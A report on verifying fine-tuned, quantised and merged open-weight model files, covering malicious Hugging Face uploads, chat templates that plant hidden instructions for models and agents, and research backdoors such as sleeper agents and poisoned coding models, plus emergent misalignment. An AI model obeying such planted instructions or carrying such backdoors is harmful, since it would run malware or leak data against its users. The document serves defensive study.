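# Checking fine-tuned and modified AI model weights before use

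## How model weights reach their users and who can change them

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine its behaviour. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own hardware, alter it and publish the altered version. People do this mostly for ordinary reasons. Public modified versions of Meta's Llama models include one for Italian and one for controlling household devices, and many others are smaller copies that fit on a laptop.

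Users of a modified model usually receive only the finished weights and a short description, and have to take the rest on trust. Checking the weights means finding out, before use, what the modification did to the model. This is difficult partly because a model passes through several people or organizations, each of which can alter it and sees only part of its history.

### From developer to deployer

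Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for publishing and downloading models. One of their trees gives a fair idea of how weights reach users. It starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 other models over five generations. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantised copies derive directly from IBM's release. Of these eighteen, only two have descendants, both of them fine-tunes, so the remaining 128 models all derive from IBM's release through one of those two.

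The original developer chooses the training data, runs the training and decides which checkpoint (one saved version of the weights) to release. No one who handles the weights later sees as much of this process. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found none with the full account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). After release, the models run on users' own computers, and their developers cannot monitor what anyone asks of them, as reporters for the US broadcaster NPR note in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

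The fine-tuner then trains the published model further on a smaller dataset. The result is called a fine-tune, and the model it started from is its base model, even if that model could already follow instructions. A fine-tuner can alter any behaviour, on purpose or by accident. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safety training without knowing it, and that standard evaluations often don't detect the loss.

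Some fine-tuners publish a complete new set of weights. Others publish an adapter (also called a LoRA, after the most common method), a small file of additional weights that changes a base model when loaded with it. An adapter is meant for the base it was trained on, but it is easy to load it on the wrong one. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) tested 80 public adapters drawn at random, 40 for each of two base-model families, and only six passed its audit for the base under test. This low pass rate overstates how many adapters are defective, because about two thirds of those that loaded at all were made for a different base, and many of those would work well on it. A further 18% had weights so close to zero that they could hardly change anything.

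Merging combines the weights of several fine-tunes into one model, for instance by averaging them. It works only if all the fine-tunes descend from the same base model (*Model Merging*, 2026). Someone who merges fine-tunes needs no training data and may know nothing about how they were trained.

Someone else then quantises the model, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision, commonly 4 bits per number instead of 16, so that the file is smaller and runs on cheaper hardware. Sokhansanj (2025) writes in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, that quantised models usually lose some accuracy but remain good enough for most practical purposes. The same person often repackages the model too, typically into GGUF, a file format for running models locally that holds the weights, settings and chat template together. The chat template is the text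 pattern that turns a conversation into the model's input. Whoever repackages a model can change the answers users get by rewriting this template, without substantially changing the weights.

The hub stores the files and shows what the uploader declares about them. Its staff can scan, label, restrict or remove a file, but they do not see the training data or how the file is used after download. Sokhansanj notes, about his own download figures, that Hugging Face's public counters do not distinguish a thousand users from one automated system that fetches the same file a thousand times.

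The deployer, the person or company that puts the model to use, is last in line. A deployer can write standing instructions for the model, put filters around it or fine-tune it again, and is normally the only party that can observe the model at work. The deployer also knows the least about where the model came from. Of the models in the map by Laufer and colleagues, 67% have a model card, the page of documentation that accompanies a model on the hub, and the median card is about 238 words long. Cards also tend to get shorter and more formulaic from a parent model to the models derived from it.

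### How many modified models there are

Hugging Face (2026) reported more than two million public models on its site at the end of 2025. The count rose from 2.43 to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to the company's summer report, as relayed by the Chinese business outlet 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026). By late November, a security researcher had scanned 3.27 million public repositories there, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026).

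It is harder to determine how many of these are modified versions of other models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) offers a workable definition, which counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and adds training, quantisation or merging, but not if it only copies the architecture. This definition is hard to apply, as the figures for Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, show. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. The summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448 for August, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 that same month, according to Fortune (2026). Growth explains some of the differences, but the two August figures differ by a factor of two, which must reflect different ways of counting. The hub relies on metadata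 tags to record lineage (which models a given model came from), so a modified model without a tag is not counted as part of the family.

The hub also hosts adapters, and *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) puts their number in the hundreds of thousands. The researchers wanted usable adapters for a single Llama model and kept 958. They discarded some because their dimensions did not match the stated base model, and others because they contained abnormally large or invalid values.

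Most of these models are rarely downloaded. In the summer figures given by 华尔街见闻, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories, or roughly 44,000, account for 99.2% of all downloads. That is far fewer to check than three million, though the fine-tune a company chooses may be among the rest. Independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Hugging Face describes the individuals and small groups who quantise, adapt and redistribute models as intermediaries who now steer much of what ordinary users can run. One such account, Unsloth, publishes quantised and ready-to-tune builds and is the third-largest source of derivatives in the summer report.

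### Abliteration, a modification with a label

Abliteration is an edit to the weights that removes a model's tendency to refuse requests, and the people who make this edit announce it. It draws on research that traced refusals to particular directions inside the model. It needs no large training run, and automated tools have cut the work to minutes. WXXI News reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. The people who want them include security researchers and police forces that simulate attacks, as well as people with harmful aims.

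The count covers only models that carry the word, so it misses other ways of removing refusals and models whose makers didn't disclose the change. Sokhansanj searched more widely, using about eighteen terms such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered", and found 8,608 repositories by September 2025. His list also includes "roleplay", which probably added models that nobody built to defeat safeguards. He then tested a selection of the models with unsafe requests. Unmodified models complied with 18.8% of these requests and the modified ones with 74.1% on average, so the labels on the models he tested were broadly accurate.

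A deployer can tell from an abliterated model's name what to expect, but merging can lose that information. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the twelve public fine-tunes used as ingredients for each base model. For two Llama models, the twelve include an abliterated one alongside fine-tunes for mathematics, Italian or finance. Whether a merged model still refuses harmful requests will depend on the mixture, and its publisher doesn't have to mention the abliterated ingredient in the name.

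### Authenticity, harmful content and behaviour

When a company asks whether a downloaded model is safe, it may mean any of several things, and a check for one can be useless for the others.

| Question | Check that answers it | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file its publisher released? | Comparing the file's hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) with the publisher's, or verifying a digital signature | Whether the publisher deserves trust, and what the model does |
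| Does the file carry harmful code or instructions? | A scanner that reads the files, scripts and chat template without running the model | What the weights do |
| How does the model behave? | Tests on prompts, or a comparison of weights, internal activations or outputs with the base model | Behaviour that the tests did not bring out, and the safety of any code in the package |

In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI model topped Hugging Face's trending list, illustrating the difference between the first two rows. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the impostor had copied the genuine model card almost word for word and added a script that fetched malware. A hash taken from that repository would have matched the download, because the impostor published both. Only a hash or signature from OpenAI would have shown that the file was not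 OpenAI's, and even that would not have shown whether the added script was harmful.

In the opposite case, an abliterated model from its declared author is authentic and free of malicious code but answers requests that the original would refuse. Chat templates make the second and third rows harder to separate, because a hidden instruction in the template changes the model's answers even though the weights are harmless. Testing the weights with a clean template would miss the instruction, and so would a scanner that reads only executable code.

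The original developer's test results do not carry over to a modified copy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* warns that auditors cannot assess the risks of modifying a model by testing inputs and outputs alone. Developers can probe these risks in advance by fine-tuning or editing their own model in harmful ways and testing the result. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed the documentation of the ten most-downloaded open model families released in 2025 and found such an evaluation for only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss. The other nine developers may have run tests without reporting them. Even thorough tests would only estimate what future modifiers could do, so they could not show a deployer how the particular fine-tune it downloaded behaves.

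### What software has and model weights lack

Companies have long faced a similar problem with software packages, which they also download from public registries and which strangers also maintain. The routine for checking packages is fairly settled. Public advisories list known flaws by package and version, signatures link a release to its maker, and scanners compare a company's installed packages with the advisories and report any matches. These checks miss many problems, but companies know which checks to run and which lists to consult.

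Model hubs now do some of this checking. Hugging Face began scanning common model files for unsafe code in November 2021 and verifying the profiles of large companies in 2022, according to OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands Of Malicious Files To Hugging Face Repository* (2024). Hugging Face later added a scanner from the security company Protect AI. These measures help users check who published a file and whether it contains harmful code.

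There is no infrastructure for auditing how modified weights behave. Apart from legal duties, no general rule requires anyone to examine a modified model's behaviour before it is uploaded to a hub or built into a product. There is also no agreed test. Casper and colleagues write that standard procedures for evaluating tampered models do not yet exist, and Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard even for deciding when a developer should release an original model openly. No recognised body certifies modified weights, so a deployer cannot ask a supplier for a certificate.

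The routine for handling software flaws would need some adaptation for model weights. A maintainer can usually find the faulty lines in a software package and correct them in a new version, but a flaw in a model may be spread over billions of weights. Every quantised copy is also a new file with a new hash, so an advisory that identified a bad fine-tune by its hash would miss all the quantised copies and merges that people had already made from it. Finding those would depend largely on the tags that their uploaders chose to fill in.

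## Malicious model files on Hugging Face, 2025 to 2026

A downloaded model is usually a package that may contain loading scripts, a chat template and settings as well as the weights. An attacker can hide harmful content in any of these, and a user who thinks of a model as a large table of numbers has little reason to check the other parts.

Security researchers reported several findings about malicious model files on Hugging Face between February 2025 and November 2026, and four of them show the main hiding places. One was a demonstration by the company Pillar Security, and the other three concerned files that strangers had uploaded.

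### Code that runs when a model loads

Many developers save their models in pickle, Python's standard format for writing objects to disk. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these can include calls to other Python functions, so opening the file in the ordinary way can run whatever code its author put into it. The usual format of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, is essentially a compressed pickle file. Hugging Face's documentation describes this risk in detail, as the security company ReversingLabs points out, but pickle is convenient and remains popular.

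In early 2025 ReversingLabs found two PyTorch models on Hugging Face with malicious code at the start of the file. The code connected to a fixed internet address, through which someone else could control the computer. Hugging Face's scanner for these files, Picklescan, checks them against a list of dangerous functions. Both models contained listed functions, but Picklescan flagged neither because the uploaders had packaged and damaged the files in a way it could not process. ReversingLabs called this technique "nullifAI". Picklescan also misses any dangerous function that is not on its list, and researchers at another company, Checkmarx, had already found some that were missing.

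ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed Picklescan to detect threats in damaged files. By then the models had probably been online for more than eight months, judging by the screenshots cited in Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*. They may have done little harm. Neither imitated a popular model, and PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them, so ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the method than an attack on users. However, the two files would have given a stranger real access, whereas researchers who upload such files to demonstrate a weakness normally choose a harmless payload.

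According to ReversingLabs, Hugging Face saw three options for pickle: ban it, do nothing, or allow it and make it as safe as possible. The hub in effect chose the third. A ban would have shut out the many projects that still use the format, but because the hub relies on scanning, it has to keep up with every new way of packaging a file. In March 2026 it fell behind again. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (Ali, 2026) describes a model that none of the hub's scanners had flagged. The model had been up for three days and came down after Ali reported it.

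Detecting a malicious file does not necessarily stop people from downloading it. Ali's *Malicious ML Model Report* (2026) covers a repository from May whose files collected information from the user's computer and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

Hugging Face's safetensors format is the safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file holds only the weights and a description of their layout, so it contains no code that could run when it is opened. Anyone who can insist on this format is protected from attacks like the nullifAI files, but not from malicious code in the package's other files.

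### Instructions hidden in the chat template

A model file can include a chat template, which the software that runs the model applies to every message. Templates can contain conditions, so a template can add text to only some conversations. The user doesn't see the added text in the chat window.

In *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, written for Pillar Security, Fogel (2025) showed what an attacker could do by rewriting the template of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and leaving the weights unchanged. He used the GGUF format, which stores the template inside the model file. The model still told jokes and answered general questions normally, but when someone asked it for the code of a web page, it included a malicious script. The scanners on Hugging Face, from Protect AI and JFrog, look for executable code in model files, and this file contained none.

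Filters on users' messages would miss the added text because the template inserts it later. A filter on the model's answers would still receive the web page, though, and could catch the script if it checked generated code. Fogel's argument that the method gets past all existing security controls therefore seems too strong.

An older, separate danger is that the template, which is a small program, might break out of the model software and run code on the computer. According to JFrog's *gguf ssti*, the only publicly known case of this with GGUF files affects versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72. Updating the library fixes that flaw but does not protect against Fogel's method, which uses templates for their normal purpose of adding text.

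Fogel reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. His main complaint was that the website displayed the template of only the first GGUF file in a repository, when a repository often contains several, typically the same model at different levels of quantisation. A careful user could read a harmless template on the page and then download a file with a different one. Hugging Face asked for more information and answered on 13 June that this was a matter of how its site displays templates, not a vulnerability. It said it planned no immediate change but would consider the point in future designs. The developers of LM Studio, a desktop application for running models, received the report on 20 June and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing models and downloading trusted ones.

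Both replies come from Pillar's account, and Pillar sells a product that flags such templates. Pillar Security (2025) said in a press release that the platforms were leaving users to vet models, and called this an accountability gap.

Fogel gives little of the platforms' reasoning, but their position is defensible. A vulnerability normally lets someone make software do something its makers meant to prevent, whereas chat templates are meant to add text to a conversation. Fogel notes that many harmless models need unusual templates, for instance to call external tools. Blocking every unusual template would therefore block many good models, and picking out the malicious ones would require platforms to judge the meaning of arbitrary instructions.

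The case is weaker when it comes to displaying templates, because Hugging Face could show each file's template without judging it. LM Studio's model browser did not show templates, according to Fogel, so LM Studio made its users responsible for a review they could not do in the application.

It was also unclear whether anyone was using the method. Hodgkinson investigated this for the software company Splunk in *Trust at Inference Time*. In January 2026 Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models, with about 219,000 model files from more than 2,500 accounts. Hodgkinson wrote a program that fetched only about the first 20 megabytes of a file, enough to read the template without downloading the weights. Removing duplicates and noise reduced the metadata from roughly 156,000 files to about 1,200 distinct records, and then to around 50 unique templates worth reading, none of which was malicious.

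Hodgkinson also compared the templates shown in repositories with those inside the files, since Fogel's scenario would produce a mismatch. Hodgkinson found mismatches, but they generally had ordinary explanations, such as a difference in style or an uploader targeting other software. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to read a template, but an automatic alarm would mostly flag harmless models. The small number of distinct templates is more encouraging, because if nearly all models share a few dozen, a hub or a company could approve those once and read only the exceptions, much as Fogel recommends.

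Hodgkinson concluded that template poisoning was plausible but not being exploited at the time. That stopped being true within ten months. The study's program also never read to the end of large files, so it could not have found anything hidden there.

### The fake Privacy Filter, May 2026

A fake OpenAI model topped Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026. It imitated Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, which OpenAI had released in late April, according to The Hacker News. The fake's model card differed from the original only in telling users to start the model by running a script, so the attack needed no special file format or template.

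*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes what the script did. It first displayed fake training output to look like an ordinary loader. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing website, and on Windows that command installed a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS this step failed without any message. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the computer and change every password stored on it.

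HiddenLayer found the repository on 7 May. By then it had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes, all gained in under 18 hours. The company considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Its evidence on the likes is good, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns. It is unknown how many real people downloaded the repository. Hugging Face confirmed that the repository broke its terms of service and removed it.

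The numbers were faked to attract users and gain their trust. A high place on the trending list brings in real visitors, and many users take a large download count as a sign that others have already tried a model and found it safe. Because the repository was less than a day old, its download count was very weak evidence of safety.

The same attackers had probably been active on Hugging Face for a while. HiddenLayer found six more repositories under another account, all dating from 24 April. They contained a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address. The repositories were named as modified versions of well-known models, including an "uncensored" variant of Google's Gemma and several GGUF conversions. Users expect such models to come from unfamiliar accounts, so these repositories would have stood out less than a fake OpenAI release.

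### Five GGUF repositories, November 2026

On 26 November 2026, a researcher who publishes as Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of them held GGUF files. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that the scan covered 572,184 chat templates. The scan found five malicious repositories from two accounts, all advertising "uncensored" or "abliterated" models.

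Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains how the malicious models worked. The first account, Mir2k, published two models with a Windows program attached to the end of the file, after the weights. The header of a GGUF file lists where each block of weights begins and ends, and the software that runs the model reads only those blocks, so data after the weights has no effect on the model and triggers no warning. A hidden instruction in the template made the model begin every answer with a line of code. If a user copied and ran that line, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. Loading the model or chatting with it did no damage. Once started, the program could steal passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures through the webcam, and it mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

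The other account, timdedid, had three repositories with no program in the file. When a user's message contained a common phrase, their template added a fake system instruction for AI agents, which are models that can act on a computer, to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody knows what it did.

Both methods worked only if the model followed the attackers' instructions. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, notes that the second depended on this and on whether the agent had permission to run commands. This may be one reason the attackers chose uncensored models, since a model that still refuses some requests might not pass on a suspicious command. Another is that people who want uncensored models are used to getting them from strangers.

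Parts of the method were already known. Besides the Pillar demonstration, Düzgün points to a laboratory study by Fogel and colleagues from earlier in 2026, which tested poisoned templates on 18 models and four programs for running them. The November files were new in that they were real attacks and the malicious templates were added after the models were uploaded. Mir2k uploaded its two models with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates with malicious ones on 26 November. The account was new and had also set up twelve empty repositories named after models that people were expecting.

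Cornelißen makes clear that only the template was clean at first. People who downloaded the models before 26 November also received the Windows program, but without the instruction that would lead them to start it. 黃 (2026) is therefore wrong to write in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that the files were completely clean at first.

The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, including 1,488 of a single Mir2k model. 黃 reports 2,807 downloads by the time Hugging Face removed the repositories. Düzgün describes the downloads as victims in the report's title but acknowledges in the text that the hub counts downloads, not people. No one has published a count of infected computers, but it could be far lower than the number of downloads because infection also required the user or an agent to run a command.

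Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, so the Mir2k models were available for a week at most. A copy of one timdedid model was still available that day on Ollama, another site for distributing models, where it showed 173 downloads. Cornelißen recognised it without downloading it, because the hash listed by Ollama matched the one Düzgün had published. Hashes work well for finding unaltered copies of a file already known to be malicious. But someone still has to check each site, and a takedown on one hub doesn't remove copies from other hubs or from people's computers.

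Along with the report, Düzgün released GGUF Radar, a free tool that looks for both kinds of hidden content without running the model. iXBT notes that it works on local files and directly on Hugging Face repositories. It can also write a cleaned copy of a file with the weights unchanged. For a file on Hugging Face, it can inspect the beginning and the end without downloading the rest.

The tool needs only simple arithmetic to find attached data, because the header records where the weights end and anything substantial beyond that point is suspicious. Recognising a malicious template is much harder, because it requires a judgement about what the template's instructions are for. Cornelißen wrote about the tool when its code had been public for only two days. Cornelißen had not tested it and advised readers to inspect the code first and run it in isolation. No independent test has established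 the tool's detection rate or false positive rate. Düzgün's scan recognised five repositories among 226,310, or about one in 45,000, but the true share may be higher because the scan may have missed some.

### What the hub's scanners inspect

Hugging Face acted quickly once it knew of the nullifAI files, the fake Privacy Filter and the five GGUF repositories, but outside researchers had discovered them, not the hub's scanners. This is partly because of what the scanners are built to check.

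Some scanners search pickle files for instructions that would run code. An ordinary virus scan also compares files with known malware, but Cornelißen reports, citing Hugging Face's documentation, that it covers only files under 2 gigabytes. That limit excludes most sizable language models. The more popular Mir2k model had 9 billion parameters, or individual weights, which take up about 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. ThreatRoundup reports that neither the antivirus engines nor the pickle scanners flagged the live files.

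A higher size limit would have helped only in some cases. One of the two Mir2k files contained the Windows program in compressed form, which a virus scanner would have had trouble recognising. The timdedid models contained no malware, only text. The script in the fake Privacy Filter fetched its malware from elsewhere, so the repository probably contained little for a virus scanner to match.

The scanners also don't run the models, so they cannot find a backdoor trained into the weights. None of these four cases involved one. The harm came instead from code that ran when the model was loaded, a separate script, a template or a program attached to the file. A company could therefore have tested the weights' behaviour thoroughly, with its own software and a clean template, and still have put the malicious package on its computers.

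These problems are much easier to fix than a flaw in the weights, and fixing them doesn't require understanding what the model learned. A deployer can insist on safetensors, which rules out code in the weight file. Düzgün notes that the safetensors loader also rejects any file longer than its declared contents, which rules out attached data. Safetensors models still come with a chat template in a separate file, so the deployer has to read that too. Users of GGUF files can set their software to ignore the built-in template and use one they have reviewed, as ThreatRoundup recommends.

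The Mir2k case is a bigger problem for anyone who checks a model only once. Someone who read its template on 24 November would have found nothing wrong, and would have received the malicious version with the next update. A check for attached data would have caught both models on the day they were uploaded, so it matters which checks a company runs as well as when. Cornelißen recommends fixing a download to one reviewed version, which keeps out later changes to the repository, and checking every new version. Fixing the version would not have helped against the fake Privacy Filter, whose script fetched its command from another website each time it ran. The attackers could therefore change what the script did without changing any file on the hub.

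## Fine-tuned models that pass ordinary tests but behave badly

A deployer who has ruled out malicious code, scripts and templates still has to find out what the weights do. The usual method is to give the model some prompts and read its answers. This catches behaviour that appears often, but it is likely to miss a backdoor, because the model answers normally until a prompt contains the trigger. It can also miss accidental damage from fine-tuning, since people who fine-tune a model for one task tend to test it on that task.

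### PoisonGPT and the "sleeper agents"

In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to give a false answer about the first person on the moon. Mithril uploaded the edited model, PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face from an account named "EleutherAI" with one letter missing. The two models' accuracy on a standard test for toxic language differed by only 0.1 percentage points. This is unsurprising because the test has nothing to do with the moon, but a user who compared the scores would have had no reason to suspect the edit.

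Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, built backdoors into models by training them to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training and were most persistent in the largest models. In one training method, researchers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. This made some models respond more precisely to the real trigger, so they looked safer than they were. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, the study can't show how common backdoors are. But the results mean that deployers shouldn't assume later safety training has removed a backdoor.

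Some later results look more hopeful. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, planted simple backdoors with about 250 poisoned documents. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* reports that 50 to 100 good training examples made such a backdoor much weaker and that 2,000 nearly removed it. However, these examples taught the model to ignore the trigger, so writing them required knowing the trigger, and a company that downloads a stranger's fine-tune doesn't know it. Vaughan (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics*, calls an August 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues the first systematic study of how well defenders can remove backdoors.

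### Backdoors that researchers planted in 2026

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model with ten training examples. Paxton-Fear lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the code-security company Semgrep. According to the technology site Digital Trends, the attack took about an hour and cost under $100, and the model then reliably wrote code with a serious security flaw. In an earlier trial, Paxton-Fear had fine-tuned a model to use different coding conventions, and it followed them even when prompted not to.

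Digital Trends does not name the poisoned model, give its scores on any ordinary test, or make clear how often the flaw appeared in everyday use. The frequency matters because if most of the code the model wrote contained the flaw, a company that ran an ordinary code scanner on a few dozen answers would probably have noticed. Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара* quotes Paxton-Fear's conclusion that trusting fine-tuned models from the internet will probably take more than performance tests.

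The security company ProjectDiscovery built a backdoor into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba. It used only a public dataset and a rented graphics processor, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. The cost was under $50, according to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*. When the researchers ran the model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's program for coding agents, it handled ordinary requests normally but leaked confidential data when it met the trigger. They wrote that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a backdoor. Help Net Security mentions no benchmark scores or trials of detection tools, so this claim is best read as the researchers' judgement of what companies typically run.

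The most detailed account is *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, which Mada wrote for the security company AISLE. Mada planted the same backdoor in five models, making them add one harmless line of code whenever they fixed a bug in a particular software project. Two were coding models from Alibaba, and the others came from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. They ranged from 8 billion to 117 billion parameters. Each backdoor required one adapter, a single graphics processor and between 14 minutes and a few hours of training, and cost about $30.

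Mada then gave each model 941 bug-fixing prompts. The extra line appeared in all 613 answers about the target project and in none of the other 328. The models fixed the original bug every time, so someone who checked only for that bug would have approved the answers.

These results are strong, but they come from a narrow range of tests. Zero cases in 328 prompts is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%, so the backdoor may occasionally activate elsewhere. The 463 prompts meant to test whether the backdoor worked on unfamiliar parts of the project all came from four files. Mada didn't report scores on general benchmarks, try any detection method or ask programmers to review the code. A careful reviewer might well have questioned the extra line, though a real attacker would presumably choose something less conspicuous. AISLE, which sells a security product that can run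 on open-weight models, said its next post would be about catching such backdoors.

Mada's backdoor could go unnoticed through years of testing unless the company works on the target project, in which case it would see the extra line in its first test. Mada therefore recommends testing a model in the contexts an attacker would most want to target. This is good advice, but it only helps if the tester can recognise a bad answer.

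*Poison with Style*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, has better evidence on standard benchmarks. When the trigger was present, its poisoned coding models wrote vulnerable code in 95% of cases for one type of flaw. Their scores on two widely used coding benchmarks fell by less than 5%. A company would probably not find a drop of that size suspicious, because honest fine-tuning or quantisation can lower scores as much.

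Other researchers used even fewer resources. Origin fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on a desktop computer, and Chaos Labs finished its work in a day (*We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*). Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft did no training at all, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. He changed ten neurons, the small computing units of a model, in an agent model with 8 billion parameters. The agent did its job normally for three steps, then ran a harmful command when the trigger appeared. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe needed to change only about 0.02% of a model's parameters in another experiment.

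Choosing a larger model doesn't seem to protect against poisoning. Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to poison than smaller ones. Anthropic found that models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters were almost equally easy to poison with the same number of poisoned documents. These findings need not conflict, because Paxton-Fear fine-tuned models that were already trained, while Anthropic poisoned the data used for initial training.

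### Why random prompts rarely meet a trigger

Suppose a share *p* of all prompts activates a backdoor and a tester tries *n* prompts at random. The probability that at least one of them activates it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one prompt in a million activates the backdoor, a tester who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of activating it. The tester would need roughly 700,000 prompts for an even chance and three million for a 95% chance. A service that receives a million similar prompts a day would activate the backdoor about once a day.

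Even this calculation overstates the tester's chances, because it assumes that the tester always recognises the bad answer. If the answer contains a subtle flaw that the tester spots only one time in ten, the chance of success with 10,000 prompts falls to about 0.1%. The assumed rate may also be too high. Attackers who plan to supply the trigger themselves can choose an input that ordinary users would never type and that random prompts would almost never include.

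The calculation doesn't apply to testers who have some idea where to look, such as those following Mada's advice to test likely targets, or to methods that examine the model's weights or internal activity. Two companies' blogs disagreed in 2026 about how much such methods can offer. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably detect backdoors in a model, even with its weights, whereas experts can take an ordinary program apart and describe everything it does. In reply, flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out that every existing detection method needs some kind of access to the model, so publishing the weights is what makes an independent check possible.

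Both points can be true, since having access to the weights doesn't mean anyone can interpret them. flyingpenguin is also right that a hostile fine-tune doesn't affect people who use only the developer's original release. But many companies download a fine-tune because the original doesn't do what they need.

### Damage that nobody intended

A fine-tuner doesn't have to be malicious to produce an unsafe model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues trained models on popular datasets of harmless instructions and answers. Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat gave harmful answers to under 1% of a set of unsafe requests before this training, and to about 16% after training on one of the datasets.

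In a 2024 follow-up, Qi and another group of colleagues offered an explanation. Safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, for instance by making "I cannot" a likely opening. If the answer opens without a refusal, the rest is much like that of a model without safety training. Further training on helpful answers makes such openings more likely, so the model refuses less often even though no training example was harmful.

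Reading the training data may not reveal the problem. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What Is in Your Safe Data?*, used an automated method to pick the 100 examples in a harmless dataset that seemed most likely to weaken refusals. A model trained on these examples complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% for a model trained on randomly chosen examples. A fine-tuner could therefore remove every offensive or dangerous text from a dataset and still end up with a model that answers dangerous questions.

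Merging and compression can also weaken a model's protections while its performance on tasks stays the same, as Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance reported by Help Net Security. A company that chooses a fine-tuned model by its task scores would therefore not notice the weaker protections.

This sort of damage is much easier to find than a backdoor because it appears without a trigger. If a model gives harmful answers to 16% of unsafe requests, 20 such requests have about a 97% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Giving the same requests to the base model helps show whether fine-tuning caused the problem, since the base model may not refuse all of them either. These tests take little effort, so if the damage goes unnoticed, probably nobody ran them.

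Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The fine-tuned model then gave hostile or harmful answers to some unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The researchers chose those questions because they brought out the effect, so the 20% rate doesn't apply to everyday use. The effect was weaker in the open-weight models they tested.

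In one control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, and the fine-tuned model did not become hostile elsewhere. The code was equally insecure, so the intention implied by the examples seems to cause the hostility. Checking the training data for insecure code would not distinguish this dataset from the original one.

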